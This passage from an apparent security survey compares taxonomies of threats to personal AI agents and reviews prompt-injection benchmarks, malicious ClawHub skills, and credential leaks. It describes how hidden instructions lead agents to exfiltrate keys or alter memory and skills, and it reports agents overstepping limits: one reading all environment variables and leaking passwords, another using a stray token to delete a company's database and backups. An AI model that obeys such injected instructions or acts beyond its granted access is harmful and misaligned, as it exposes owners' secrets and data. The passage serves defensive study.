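The distinction between credential theft and credential abuse matters for defence. A rule that blocks connections to unknown servers may stop a tool from sending a key to the attacker, but the tool could still use the key from the victim's computer to contact an allowed service, such as the victim's own model provider. The taxonomy places credential abuse under confidentiality, but the examples Hu and colleagues give, such as unexpected costs and service disruption, relate more to availability.

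One of MITRE's cases shows how such a tool could reach users. In January 2026, researchers published a poisoned skill on OpenClaw's marketplace as a proof of concept. When run, the skill could execute any code on the user's computer, including code to steal credentials. The researchers exploited flaws in the marketplace's programming interface to make the skill appear trustworthy, and it was downloaded more than 4,000 times within an hour. Because they had manipulated signs of trust, the download count is poor evidence of how many people ran the skill.

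### Malicious skills on ClawHub

Criminals published malicious skills on the same marketplace, ClawHub. Reported counts of these skills range from dozens to well over a thousand, mainly because sources counted different things.

| Source of the count | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Koi Security | 341 of 2,857 skills | Skills identified as malicious |
| Snyk | 76 | Malicious payloads that staff confirmed by hand |
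| Snyk | 534 of 3,984 skills | Skills with a critical finding |
| Snyk | 1,467 of 3,984 skills | Skills with any security finding |

Snyk's ToxicSkills study found 1,467 skills with some form of vulnerability or malicious pattern, according to Penligent, which, like Snyk, is a security company. The study, published on 5 February, confusingly calls them "1467 Malicious Payloads" in its title (Snyk, 2026). Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* supports Penligent's description. It reports 76 confirmed malicious cases and explains that many of the scanner's lower-risk warnings, such as those for fetching third-party material or handling a credential carelessly, do not make a skill malicious.

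There were therefore 76 malicious payloads, while 1,467 skills had at least one finding of any kind. If each payload was in a different skill, about 1.9% of the scanned skills were malicious, compared with the 36.8% that had a finding. The title also refers to prompt injection in 36% of skills, which appears to mean all the skills with a finding.

Koi's 341 malicious skills make up 11.9% of those it scanned, a much higher share than Snyk's. The two companies examined different collections, and Snyk counted only payloads that its staff had checked, so the difference does not show that malicious skills became rarer or more common. Wang and colleagues cite a Cisco finding that 26% of about 31,000 agent skills contained at least one vulnerability, but this is not a count of malicious skills, since a vulnerability can be an accidental programming error.

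Penligent attributes part of the problem to a coordinated campaign called ClawHavoc. Snyk also told users to look for particular malicious skills and remove them, so the threat existed outside the laboratory. But all these figures count the skills on offer, not the people who installed one or lost a credential.

### Thefts from programmers' computers

Attacks on programmers provide clearer evidence of theft. In the s1ngularity attack of August 2025, criminals published malicious versions of software packages that programmers build into their own work. According to Docker, which makes software for running programs in isolation, the malicious code looked for passwords, access tokens and cryptocurrency wallets. If the computer had an AI coding agent installed, the code also used the agent to search for secrets. The attackers stored what they stole in public repositories, where other people could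 find it too.

The criminals were already running code on the victim's computer when they used the agent as a convenient way to search its files. They could have searched the files in other ways.

Sonar analysed a later series of attacks called Shai-Hulud. The malware in one version searched more than 80 environment variables (settings the operating system passes to programs) and more than 130 file locations. Sonar calls it the first real supply chain attack designed to persist through AI coding agents' sessions. Both campaigns targeted programmers, who tend to keep many valuable keys on their machines, so they are weaker evidence of the risk to someone whose agent only handles mail.

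### Disclosure without an attacker

The largest documented example of accidental disclosure involves Anthropic's Claude Code. When a user approves a command and chooses not to be asked again, the agent saves the command in a settings file in the project folder. If the command includes a password, the agent often saves that too. A programmer who publishes the folder on GitHub may publish the password with it.

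*The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub* (Smith, 2026) reports that the security company Apiiro found 2,539 distinct secrets, including database passwords and API keys, in 1,994 public repositories. Some were in the current settings file, and others were in older versions of the projects. *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that others were in saved chats with the agent. Deleting the settings file does not remove the secrets, because the project's history keeps the earlier version.

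InternetUA's *Claude Code допоміг злити на GitHub 31 тисячу паролів і ключів* (2026) reports that 1,122 of more than 104,000 published settings files contained genuine secrets. It also reports that GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked credentials, found 31,088 unique secrets in 23,276 repositories. Of those secrets, 5,343, or about 17%, still worked when GitGuardian found them. Nobody has established how many of the exposed credentials criminals have used.

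In 263 repositories, the AI agent itself or its automated process on GitHub had saved the secret to the project's history. Anthropic's documentation advises users to keep the settings file out of the history, but the software did not automatically exclude it in each repository. Users had been reporting the problem since August 2025. After the findings, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code's development, said the team was considering a built-in scan for secrets and changes to how permissions work.

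Code changes made with AI assistance exposed secrets at about twice the rate of changes by human developers in 2025, according to GitGuardian figures in *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents. This comparison does not prove that the assistants caused the difference, because people who use them may be less experienced or may work on different kinds of project. The entry also reports nearly 29 million exposed secrets, but that total covers all of public GitHub, not just AI-assisted work.

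An agent can also disclose secrets while trying to solve an ordinary problem. *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, November 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find a configuration file during a routine code review. It read all the computer's environment variables instead and exposed live passwords. According to the headline, the assistant admitted leaking production passwords and personnel-system tokens after reading entire configuration files in ten sessions. A model's account of its own actions can be wrong, so records of its tool calls would be better evidence.

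### Abuse without a thief

An agent can also abuse a credential when no outsider is involved. GitGuardian reports that in April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, which provides software to car businesses. The deletion took nine seconds.

NHI Management Group traces the deletion to a credential error. The agent searched its workspace for another API token and found a long-lived one in a file unrelated to its task. The token was valid and its permissions covered the deletion, so the service accepted the request.

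At PocketOS, the agent used a credential it had found, which nobody had assigned to the task. In the deletion of Summer Yue's mail, the agent used access she had deliberately given it. No outsider received the PocketOS token, so this was abuse and not theft. Revoking the token afterwards could prevent another deletion but not restore the data, and nobody could have revoked it within nine seconds.

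## How surveys and standards bodies classify these threats

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a document that contains hidden instructions. The agent follows them, finds an API key in a settings file, emails it to a stranger, and then gives the user a good summary. This event includes indirect prompt injection, misuse of the mail tool and credential theft, so someone who had to file it under a single heading could reasonably choose any of the three.

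Surveys classify these threats by different criteria. Li and colleagues, in the founding survey of personal agents, group them by the security principle that fails. *The Emerged Security and Privacy of LLM Agent* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) separates threats that come with the language model from those that arise only in agents. *AI Agents Under Threat* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) groups threats by gaps in knowledge. In two surveys from 2026, Wang and colleagues classify attacks by the layer of an OpenClaw agent they hit, and Baek and colleagues record several attributes of each threat.

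| Survey | Question | Main groups |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 2024 | Which principle fails? | Confidentiality, integrity, reliability |
| He and colleagues, 2024 | Does the threat come from the model? | Inherited threats, agent-specific threats |
| Deng and colleagues, 2024 | Where is knowledge lacking? | Users' inputs, internal execution, operating environments, untrusted outsiders |
| Wang and colleagues, May 2026 | Which layer does the attack hit? | Cognition, execution, interaction |
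| Baek and colleagues, September 2026 | What does the threat affect, where does it enter, what does it violate, and in which systems have researchers tested it? | 32 threat families, each with four sets of labels |

### Which principle fails

Li and colleagues' discussion of confidentiality focuses mostly on keeping user data from the company that runs the model. They discuss running the model on the user's device, computing on encrypted data, and masking names and account numbers before text leaves the device. Only one part deals with where the agent's output goes, for example when an agent passes the user's profile and schedule to a restaurant's booking software.

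Under integrity, they list three kinds of attack: adversarial attacks, backdoors (hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off) and prompt injection. Their account of prompt injection is mostly about clever wording. Their example is a direct injection, in which someone persuades an assistant that the developer's ban on changing the user's account password no longer applies.

Indirect prompt injection appears under adversarial attacks, a term from image recognition research, where changes too small for people to see can make a program misclassify a picture. Li and colleagues describe an app that feeds malicious content to an agent, which then deletes calendar events and leaks private conversations.

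The heading an attack is listed under affects which defences a reader finds. Under adversarial attacks, the survey discusses filters that detect gibberish, because some automated attacks produce unreadable text. Such a filter would probably have missed the EchoLeak email, which read like an ordinary business request. Two remedies listed under prompt injection at least apply to this kind of email: rewriting text from other apps before the model reads it, and marking that text to show its origin.

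Li and colleagues don't give credential theft its own heading, but they mention theft of local data among the traditional attacks that encryption, permissions and hardware isolation could stop. Those measures would do little to protect the user in the hidden-instructions example, because the agent already had permission to read the settings file.

### The model and the trusted computing base

A system's trusted computing base is the set of components that its security depends on. Li and colleagues argue that an LLM should not be part of this set when data must be kept confidential. A model works statistically rather than by following explicit rules, so nobody can rigorously prove that it will keep a secret when told to.

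Li and colleagues suggest that rule-based permissions may have to limit what the model can access and do. For example, the runtime could enforce a rule about where API keys may go, whatever the model produced. Keys are a fairly easy case because they are fixed strings, but a model can reword private information, and they say that tracing such information through generated text is an open problem. They also leave open whether agents still need symbolic rules for access control, so this part of the survey is a proposal.

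Their claim covers only confidentiality. To protect integrity, they suggest that agents learn to recognise abnormal inputs and ask the user when uncertain. This still relies largely on the model to detect attacks. Its judgement of what is abnormal is also statistical, so the reason for not trusting it with secrets applies here too.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, takes the broader position in its 2026 guidance. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP tells developers to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, and therefore to limit both what the model may do and what its outputs may reach. This advice applies to attacks that delete a calendar as well as those that leak a key.

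### Inherited and agent-specific threats

He and colleagues divide threats by origin. Agents inherit some from the LLM, including errors such as hallucination and attacks such as jailbreaking, prompt injection and the extraction of training data. The agent-specific group contains three kinds of attack:

- **Knowledge poisoning** puts malicious data into the training data or the agent's knowledge base.
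- **Functional manipulation** changes the steps an agent takes while its final output still looks normal.
- **Output manipulation** alters the agent's reasoning to produce a particular answer.

The key theft fits functional manipulation well, because the user receives a good summary and sees nothing wrong. It also fits prompt injection, which is in the inherited group, because hidden instructions caused it. Two of the survey's examples show the same overlap, since both attacks work by getting a model to follow instructions it should have ignored. In the prompt injection example, an attacker gets a shop's agent to announce a false half-price sale. In the functional manipulation example, a patient asks a health app for reviews of doctors, and a review written by an attacker leads the agent to book an appointment.

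The division can still help a developer decide where to look for a fix. A weakness in the model may need better training, which the developer often cannot provide, but the developer can change a tool that has too much power. Indirect injection needs both kinds of fix, because the agent inherits the model's failure to separate instructions from data, and its tools let it act on injected instructions, for example by booking an appointment.

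*A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) handles this overlap better by adding a group for threats that agents amplify, which covers weaknesses that already existed in chatbots but do more damage in agents. The survey classes about half of the attacks in the literature it reviews as native to agents.

He and colleagues' agent-specific group also includes cases where nobody attacked the agent. They cite research in which agents exploited software flaws using public reports of them, and they cite chatbots that criminals built to write phishing emails and malware. These systems did what their users wanted and the victims were other people, so the cases offer little evidence about the risk to an agent's owner.

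### Gaps in knowledge

Deng and colleagues reviewed papers published from January 2022 to April 2024 and traced agents' security problems to four gaps in knowledge:

1. Users' inputs over several steps are unpredictable.
2. The agent's internal execution is complex and hard to observe.
3. Agents run in varied environments and may behave differently in each.
4. Agents interact with outsiders that developers wrongly assume to be trustworthy.

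They give indirect prompt injection as an example of the gap about outsiders, but discuss it at length under perception, which they associate with the gap about users' inputs. They also discuss an attack through a malicious web page under supply chain threats, which they associate with the gap about internal execution. Each placement has some basis, because a hostile page comes from an outsider, enters the context and arrives as the result of a tool call. But the gap about users' inputs concerns unpredictable behavior, and a user who asks for a summary has done nothing unpredictable. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) keeps the four gaps and places indirect injection in the one about outsiders, together with MCP servers, poisoned databases and other agents.

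Deng and colleagues made one clear improvement on the founding survey by giving indirect injection its own heading, separate from direct injection and jailbreaking. They wrote that a main cause is that the agent cannot tell valid instructions from invalid ones in outside material. They also discussed excessive tool permissions, which can lead an agent to run risky commands without the user's approval.

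Credentials remained a minor topic. The survey mentions API key theft under goal hijacking, which it treats as a form of prompt injection. In the attack it describes, someone alters an application's code so that it records the user's key and sends it to the attacker.

A list of gaps is useful to researchers choosing what to study, but less useful to an owner deciding what to disconnect. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) objects more generally that decades of operating systems research already addressed these problems, and that using this knowledge is better than building new frameworks. The argument is strong for permissions and isolation, and Li and colleagues had already borrowed the trusted computing base from that research. It is weaker for hidden instructions, because an operating system can refuse to run data as code, while a model does not separate instructions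 from data.

### Layers of an agent and OWASP's list

Wang and colleagues divide OpenClaw into three layers. In the cognition layer, the model interprets instructions and makes plans. In the execution layer, the agent uses tools and runs code. In the interaction layer, the agent deals with users, services and other agents.

The survey spreads ten kinds of threat across these layers, using the same ten headings as the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications. OWASP published that list on 9 December 2025, according to CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*. The shared headings make the survey easy to use alongside OWASP's guidance, but they are not independent evidence that these are the right ten.

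The first four entries, ASI01 to ASI04, bear most directly on prompt injection, tool misuse and credential theft.

| OWASP entry | What it covers | Layer in Wang and colleagues | Part in the stolen key example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack | Someone redirects the agent from its user's objective | Cognition | Hidden instructions change what the agent does |
| ASI02, Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool harmfully | Execution | The agent emails the key |
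| ASI03, Identity and Privilege Abuse | Someone exploits credentials, identities or permissions | Interaction | The stranger obtains the key and may use it |
| ASI04, Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A skill, tool or other outside component is malicious or compromised | Execution | None, unless a tampered component supplied the document |

The other six entries are unexpected code execution, memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of people's trust in agents, and rogue agents.

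Splitting the example between layers helps a developer because Wang and colleagues list countermeasures for each layer. The developer could try to preserve the user's original goal, restrict the tools or limit what the credentials can access, and any one of these might prevent the theft.

The boundaries between headings are less clear. Wang and colleagues' example of unexpected code execution is an agent that is asked only to summarise a document, but hidden instructions lead it to upload environment variables, which may include API keys. This is almost the same event as the emailed key, and the owner has to replace the key in either case. They put it under a different heading because the agent ran a system command.

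In Wang and colleagues' survey, the particularly broad heading "identity and privilege abuse" covers leaked gateway tokens, stolen API keys and apps that request too many permissions. This improves on Li and colleagues, who had no heading for credentials, but it groups theft with excessive permissions, even though the two need different remedies.

### Four sets of labels

Baek and colleagues argue that classifying threats by one attribute at a time hides how an attack moves through a system. An attack may enter in one place, alter something in another and cause harm in a third. They examined 66 studies and represented each threat as

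**T = ⟨S, B, P, A⟩**

where S is the part of the system affected, B is the boundary between trusted and less trusted parties where the threat enters or spreads, P is the security property violated, and A is the architecture in which researchers have tested it. Each of the four can have several values.

They illustrate the benefit with two published attacks that both pass through messages between agents. One redirects the agents' behaviour, and the other extracts personal information. P separates these attacks, which a classification by boundary alone would group together.

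For the stolen key, the labels would be roughly as follows:

- **S:** reasoning and planning, action and tools.
- **B:** the boundary between the agent and the tool that supplied the document.
- **P:** goal integrity (the agent pursues its authorised objective), authorisation integrity (its actions comply with the authority it was given) and confidentiality.
- **A:** a single agent, because researchers have tested indirect injection on single agents.

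Unlike the other labels, A describes the research rather than the event. If nobody had tested this kind of attack, A would be empty, but the stranger would still have the key. Baek and colleagues warn that a missing label does not mean a kind of system is safe. The label is useful for planning tests, but not for judging whether an agent is safe to run.

The labels also leave out the order of events, as Baek and colleagues acknowledge. In the example, hidden instructions led to the theft of a credential. In Zenity's attack on Amazon's AgentCore, the researchers first obtained credentials, then used them to plant instructions in other agents' memory. The two attacks would share many labels, although a defender would need to stop them at different points.

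### The stolen key under five schemes

The table below separates the cause of the theft (the agent follows hidden instructions) from its effect (the stranger receives the key). Li and colleagues, for instance, would probably class the cause as an integrity failure and the effect as a confidentiality failure.

| Scheme | Heading for the cause | Heading for the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Integrity, under adversarial attacks | Confidentiality, with no heading for credentials |
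| He and colleagues | Prompt injection (inherited) or functional manipulation (agent-specific) | Functional manipulation |
| Deng and colleagues | Interactions with untrusted outsiders, though the detailed discussion is under users' inputs | No separate gap, but data theft appears in their summary of attacks |
| Wang and colleagues | Agent goal hijack (cognition) | Tool misuse (execution), identity and privilege abuse (interaction) |
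| Baek and colleagues | Instruction/intent hijacking | Contextual data leakage, privilege/agency escalation, credential/authority abuse |

Four of the schemes split the attack across categories. Li and colleagues divide it between two principles, He and colleagues between two origins, and Wang and colleagues among three layers. Four of Baek and colleagues' families fit it, but their notation can combine the labels in one record. Only Deng and colleagues' gaps could hold the whole attack in one group, because the hostile text comes from an untrusted outsider and everything else follows from it, though in practice they discuss such attacks in several places.

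The schemes also differ in how clearly they name the cause. The headings with "hijack" or "hijacking" in Wang and colleagues and Baek and colleagues name it directly. "Untrusted outsiders" describes where the hostile text came from. "Functional manipulation" describes what happened between the cause and the effect, and would cover both an agent misled by a malicious tool and one that had read a hostile document.

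Only the two 2026 surveys have a heading for credentials, and neither separates theft from abuse. Baek and colleagues group stolen tokens, account takeovers and misuse of delegated credentials under credential and authority abuse. An owner reading a record with that label could not tell whether someone else now has a copy of the credential.

### Harm without an attacker

The deletion of Summer Yue's mail is a different kind of test because no attacker was involved. She says a shortened version of the conversation left out her instruction to ask before acting.

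Lost instructions fit easily into Li and colleagues' scheme, which separates reliability from integrity to give internal mistakes their own category. Li and colleagues had already listed preserving context as a difficulty in 2024. Deng and colleagues have a similar category, planning threats, for plans that break the user's constraints because of weaknesses in the model, with no attacker involved. Wang and colleagues classify lost instructions under rogue agents.

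The other two surveys fit the case less well. The survey by He and colleagues includes misunderstandings among the errors that agents inherit from the model. But in Yue's case the runtime had shortened the conversation, so the model may not have misunderstood the text it received. Baek and colleagues include misaligned behaviour only where someone causes it, plants it or could exploit it as a security failure. An accidental loss of instructions has no obvious place among their 32 families, although the owner loses the same mail as in a deliberate attack.

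Deng and colleagues also describe an agent breaching confidentiality by accident. A user asks the agent to share confidential engineering notes with a colleague but forgets to give an address. The agent makes up an address based on the colleague's name and gives it access to the notes. They classify this by its cause, as hallucination, so someone looking for all the ways an agent can leak documents would have to check that category too.

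### OWASP's 2026 list for LLM applications

OWASP has a separate list for applications that use LLMs, whether or not they are agents. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) is dated 3 August and links its risks to the agentic list, to MITRE ATLAS and to other frameworks. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the ten entries in order:

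1. Prompt injection
2. Sensitive information disclosure
3. Excessive agency
4. Supply chain risks
5. Data and model poisoning
6. Unbounded consumption
7. Misinformation
8. Hidden context exposure
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses
10. Improper output handling

OWASP's top three entries all apply to the stolen key. Prompt injection is the attack, information disclosure is the result, and excessive agency is a weakness that existed before the attack, since the agent had more functions, permissions or freedom to act than it needed. Infosecurity Magazine reports that excessive agency rose from sixth place to third. OWASP's description of it includes harmful actions that follow from ambiguous or unexpected model outputs, so it also covers cases like Yue's.

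The new edition combines experts' rankings with evidence from incidents. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, said in the OWASP GenAI Security Project's September announcement (2026) that contributors had tested their judgement against thousands of real-world incidents. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third year running, but it would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone.

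OWASP attributes the low number of successful prompt injection attacks in public databases to security teams' efforts to prevent them. That is plausible, but the incident counts cannot confirm it, because a low count could also mean that attackers rarely succeed or rarely try. The ranking is therefore good evidence of what security practitioners worry about, but weaker evidence of how often people suffer harm.

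Infosecurity Magazine reports that experts' concern about sensitive information disclosure closely matches recorded incidents. In the OWASP GenAI Security Project's announcement, Michael Bargury of Zenity said the clearest agreement is on excessive agency. Investigators can often establish that either problem occurred without finding the text that misled the model.

### MITRE ATLAS and the order of an attack

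MITRE ATLAS is organised around what attackers do. It separates tactics, which are the attacker's aims at each stage, from techniques, which are the ways of achieving them. Its case studies set out an attack as a series of steps, each with a tactic, a technique and a description of what happened. An ATLAS record of the stolen key might have three main steps:

1. **Execution:** the agent reads the document and follows the hidden instructions. The technique is indirect prompt injection.
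2. **Credential access:** the agent uses a tool to read the settings file and finds the key. The technique is harvesting credentials through an agent's tools.
3. **Exfiltration:** the agent emails the key to the stranger. The technique is exfiltration through an agent's tools.

Unlike Baek and colleagues' labels, this record preserves the order of the steps. A defender can see that blocking the outgoing email would stop the theft even after the agent found the key. If the stranger later used the key, an investigator could add further steps to the record.

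ATLAS's distinction between demonstrated and realized techniques also helps readers tell laboratory results from real attacks. None of the five surveys builds that distinction into its categories, although Baek and colleagues separately record which architectures researchers have tested.

ATLAS focuses on attackers, so it has no natural category for the deletion of Yue's mail, which involved no attacker. It also depends on cases that someone has discovered and published.

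OWASP's agentic list is a more convenient starting point for a developer checking a new agent, since it also includes failures that involve no attacker. ATLAS is better suited to reconstructing a past attack or planning a realistic test. The links between OWASP's LLM list and ATLAS let a developer move from a general risk to specific attack techniques.

### Why the counts cannot be compared

Wang and colleagues divide their ten headings into 37 more specific forms, while Baek and colleagues list 32 families for agents of all kinds. The totals differ because one survey divides its subject more finely in some places, so the difference doesn't mean that OpenClaw has five more threats than agents in general.

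The same term can also cover different things. Deng and colleagues treat goal hijacking as a form of prompt injection, while Wang and colleagues treat indirect prompt injection as a form of goal hijacking. Baek and colleagues put the two in separate families. A total for "prompt injection" would therefore include goal hijacking under Deng and colleagues' scheme but not under Baek and colleagues'.

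Surveys also use "gap" in different senses. Deng and colleagues' four gaps are broad sources of insecurity. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists five gaps, but these are missing pieces of work, such as benchmarks and accountability frameworks, so the fifth is not a threat that Deng and colleagues overlooked. The survey arranges its gaps by which ones depend on others.

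Even within one scheme, categories can overlap, so counting them can overstate the number of separate threats. Baek and colleagues list token theft in two of their 32 families, credential abuse and isolation failures, and cite the same source in both. They also list instructions hidden in an agent's surroundings separately from indirect prompt injection, though the three studies cited for that entry appear under indirect injection too. They allow this overlap deliberately, to show connections between threats.

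The figures also count different things. *A Survey on Agentic Security* reports that about half of attacks are native to agents, but it counts attacks in research papers. OWASP uses expert rankings and incidents, while ATLAS collects techniques and cases. Researchers may publish many papers on an attack that criminals seldom use, and a single easy technique may cause thousands of thefts.

Suppose a registry contains 100 events identical to the theft of the key. The share attributed to prompt injection depends on how the editors classify them. It is 100% if they file each event by cause and 0% if they file by effect, because every event is then a data leak. If they apply Wang and colleagues' headings for goal hijacking, tool misuse and credential abuse to each event, a third of the resulting 300 labels refer to the injection.

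OWASP's incident data may undercount prompt injections. The owner of a stolen key may notice an unexpected bill or a login from an unfamiliar place and report a leaked credential. To report a prompt injection, the owner would also have to find the document the agent had summarised and the instructions hidden in it.

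## How often attacks succeed in tests, and what has not been tested

Published success rates for attacks in tests range from zero to more than 90%, depending on the model, the attack and what the researchers count as a success. Researchers plant the misleading text themselves, so they know what the agent read, can check what it did next, and can repeat the attack many times to count how often it works. People who investigate a real theft may never find the text that misled the agent.

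### How a test works

Most tests of indirect prompt injection follow the same steps:

1. Researchers build a simulated workplace, such as a mailbox, a calendar and a bank account full of invented data, and give the agent tools for using them.
2. They set the agent an ordinary user task, such as paying a bill.
3. They plant hostile text where the agent will read it during the task, for instance in an email. The text asks for something else, such as sending data to an outside address.
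4. When the agent stops, a program checks whether the attack reached its goal and whether the agent completed the user's task.

The attack success rate is the share of test attempts in which the attacker achieves their goal. An agent that refused every request would get the best possible score, 0%, so researchers also measure usefulness, usually called utility. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it. Utility under attack is the share of attacked cases in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects.

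Suppose researchers run 100 test cases that each contain an attack. In 60 of them the agent completes the user's task and ignores the planted text, in 20 it does what the attacker wanted, and in the other 20 it does neither, perhaps because the planted text interfered with the task. The attack success rate is 20% and the utility under attack is 60%.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as reaching the attacker's goal, so two tests with the same success rate can have measured quite different events. Baek and colleagues recommend separating three levels. In model compromise, hostile text changes the model's response. In agent compromise, it changes the agent's goal, plan or choice of action. System impact requires a verifiable result, such as an unauthorised change. If a hostile email contains an instruction to forward a colleague's note to the attacker, the attack reaches the first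 level when the agent writes that it will forward the note, the second when it calls the mail tool, and the third when the note arrives in the attacker's inbox.

### InjecAgent and AgentDojo

Two sets of tests from 2024 shaped much of the later work. One of them, InjecAgent, tested 30 LLM agents on 1,054 cases, which combine 17 tools that a user might give an agent with 62 that an attacker would want it to call. It measured direct harm to the user separately from data theft.

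AgentDojo has 97 user tasks and 629 security cases, set in simulated office, messaging, banking and travel applications. Each security case pairs a user task with an attacker's goal, so the same run measures both security and usefulness. The first experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, so their results are now mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use AgentDojo's environments and measures.

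### Passwords and personal data in a simulated bank

In *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025), Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues studied data theft in AgentDojo's banking environment. They planted text asking the agent to email out personal data it had already seen while working for the user. They tried four versions of the request on each of 16 banking tasks, giving 64 cases for each of six models. One version asked for details such as the account balance and home address, another for the password alone, and the other two for the password plus one or two other details.

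The attacks succeeded around 20% of the time on average against most models and 40% against Llama 4, the most vulnerable. They also lowered most models' completion rate on the user's tasks by 15 to 50 percentage points.

The request that left out the password worked best, succeeding in 93% of cases with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 55% with Llama 4. Of the six models, only Llama 4 ever complied with the request for the password alone.

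Alizadeh and colleagues counted an attack as successful if any sensitive data got out. By that measure, asking for one other detail along with the password made the attack more successful on most models, but usually because the agent sent the other detail and withheld the password. GPT-3.5 Turbo leaked the password in three of 16 tasks (18.75%) and Llama 4 in two (12.5%), while the other four models never leaked it. When the request included two other details, four of the six models leaked the password at least once.

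In a larger set of 48 tasks, attacks succeeded about 15% of the time on average. The rate was highest when the user had asked the agent to extract data or authorise something. These tasks resemble the attack, so the planted request may have looked like part of the user's request.

For credential theft, the results are only partly reassuring. The word "password" seemed to make the models reluctant to comply, probably because of their safety training, and the researchers found a similar pattern with other highly sensitive data. But this reluctance weakened when the request mixed the secret with ordinary details. It also depends on the model recognising a secret, which may be harder with an unlabelled token in a settings file. The personal details that leaked could help a criminal impersonate the user to a bank. Credentials can also be abused without the agent revealing them.

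### Tests on OpenClaw and its variants

The banking study used a simple agent built for the experiment. In 2026 several teams tested OpenClaw, which has memory, installable skills and access to the owner's computer.

In *From Assistant to Double Agent*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) created a benchmark for personalised agents and used it to test OpenClaw. They took 131 skills from OpenClaw's public registry that could do damage if misused, including skills for sending email, transferring cryptocurrency and resetting passwords. In each trial, the agent first called a tool whose result contained planted instructions. The attack succeeded if the agent then called the skill the attacker wanted.

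Without added protection, the attacks succeeded 34% to 67% of the time, depending on the model and the style of attack. The agents still called at least one skill in more than 95% of these trials, so the attacks mainly changed which skill the agents chose.

The team also tested attacks on long-term memory, with 40 cases for each kind. Attackers extracted a marked item in 54% to 63% of attempts and altered one in 60% to 72%. The alteration tests used direct injection, so they show what someone who can message the agent could do, which is usually more than the sender of an email could do.

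These rates are probably too high for an agent running a leading model today, because the benchmark used Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o mini, which were all old or small by 2026. Wang, Xu and colleagues also define success inconsistently. Their definition requires only a call to the target skill, which would be agent compromise, but they later say that an attack counts only if it changes something in the environment, which would be system impact.

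*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) reports that 113 of 205 attacks on QClaw, one of the variants, succeeded (about 55%). The rate was 85.7% for attacks that sought access to credentials, 80% for exfiltration, and 35.7% for attempts to evade defences, for example by tampering with logs. The attacks fall into 13 categories with an average of about 16 attacks each, so a single result changes the rate for an average-sized category by about six percentage points.

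The credential figure looks very different from the result of the banking study, where most models protected passwords, possibly because reading a settings file is routine for an agent with access to a computer, while emailing a password to a stranger is obviously suspicious. The two tests differ in too many other ways to confirm that explanation.

### Compromised memory, identity and skills

In the most realistic of these experiments, Wang, Tu and colleagues (*Your Agent, Their Asset*, 2026) ran a live OpenClaw agent on a Mac mini and connected it to working accounts with Gmail and the payment company Stripe. They designed 12 harmful outcomes, covering leaks of private data and actions that are hard to reverse, such as issuing refunds or deleting files.

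For each outcome, they wrote a request that might trigger it. They first sent this request to an unaltered agent, then repeated the test after compromising one of three kinds of stored state: the agent's memory, its identity files (which describe its persona, owner and operating rules) or its skills. In almost all cases, the compromise and the trigger happened in separate sessions. The table gives the attack success rate, averaged over five runs.

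| State of the agent | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 10.0% | 25.0% | 36.7% | 26.7% | 24.6% |
| Memory compromised | 44.2% | 80.8% | 83.3% | 89.2% | 74.4% |
| Identity files compromised | 33.1% | 63.1% | 75.4% | 85.4% | 64.3% |
| Malicious skill installed | 55.4% | 57.7% | 71.5% | 88.5% | 68.3% |

The researchers confirmed success with outside evidence, such as an email arriving at the target address or a refund appearing in Stripe's records. This standard, called system impact, is the strictest of the three levels. The first row shows how often the trigger alone led to harm, so it measures carelessness more than resistance to injection. Its figures come from 12 cases, each run five times, for 60 trials per model.

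The other rows cover attacks in which the attacker can also change the agent's stored state, and the experiment made that step fairly easy. The researchers installed the malicious skill themselves. For memory and identity files, they sent prompts that led the agent to change the files itself. The models accepted 87.5% to 100% of the memory changes and 65% to 96% of the identity changes. But the test program sent its prompts through Telegram, which owners use to give instructions, so prompts in a stranger's email or web page might have less influence.

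The OpenClaw survey by Wang and colleagues cites the rise from 24.6% to between 64% and 74% as evidence that a compromise at one stage can cause more damage later. The experiment supports this but does not measure how often an outsider could cause the initial compromise.

The researchers also counted an attack as a failure whenever the agent paused to ask for confirmation or more information. That makes sense for measuring the agent's own behaviour, but some of those attacks would have succeeded with an owner who approves nearly every request, as users of Claude Code do.

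### Results for frontier models

Newer models do much better against ordinary injections. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Of these, 8,648 succeeded, or about 3%. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The security company Gray Swan holds a similar competition several times a year. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan built the competition with the UK AI Security Institute, a US government counterpart and major AI developers. The scenarios involve actions that are hard to undo, such as leaking private data, destroying files or moving money.

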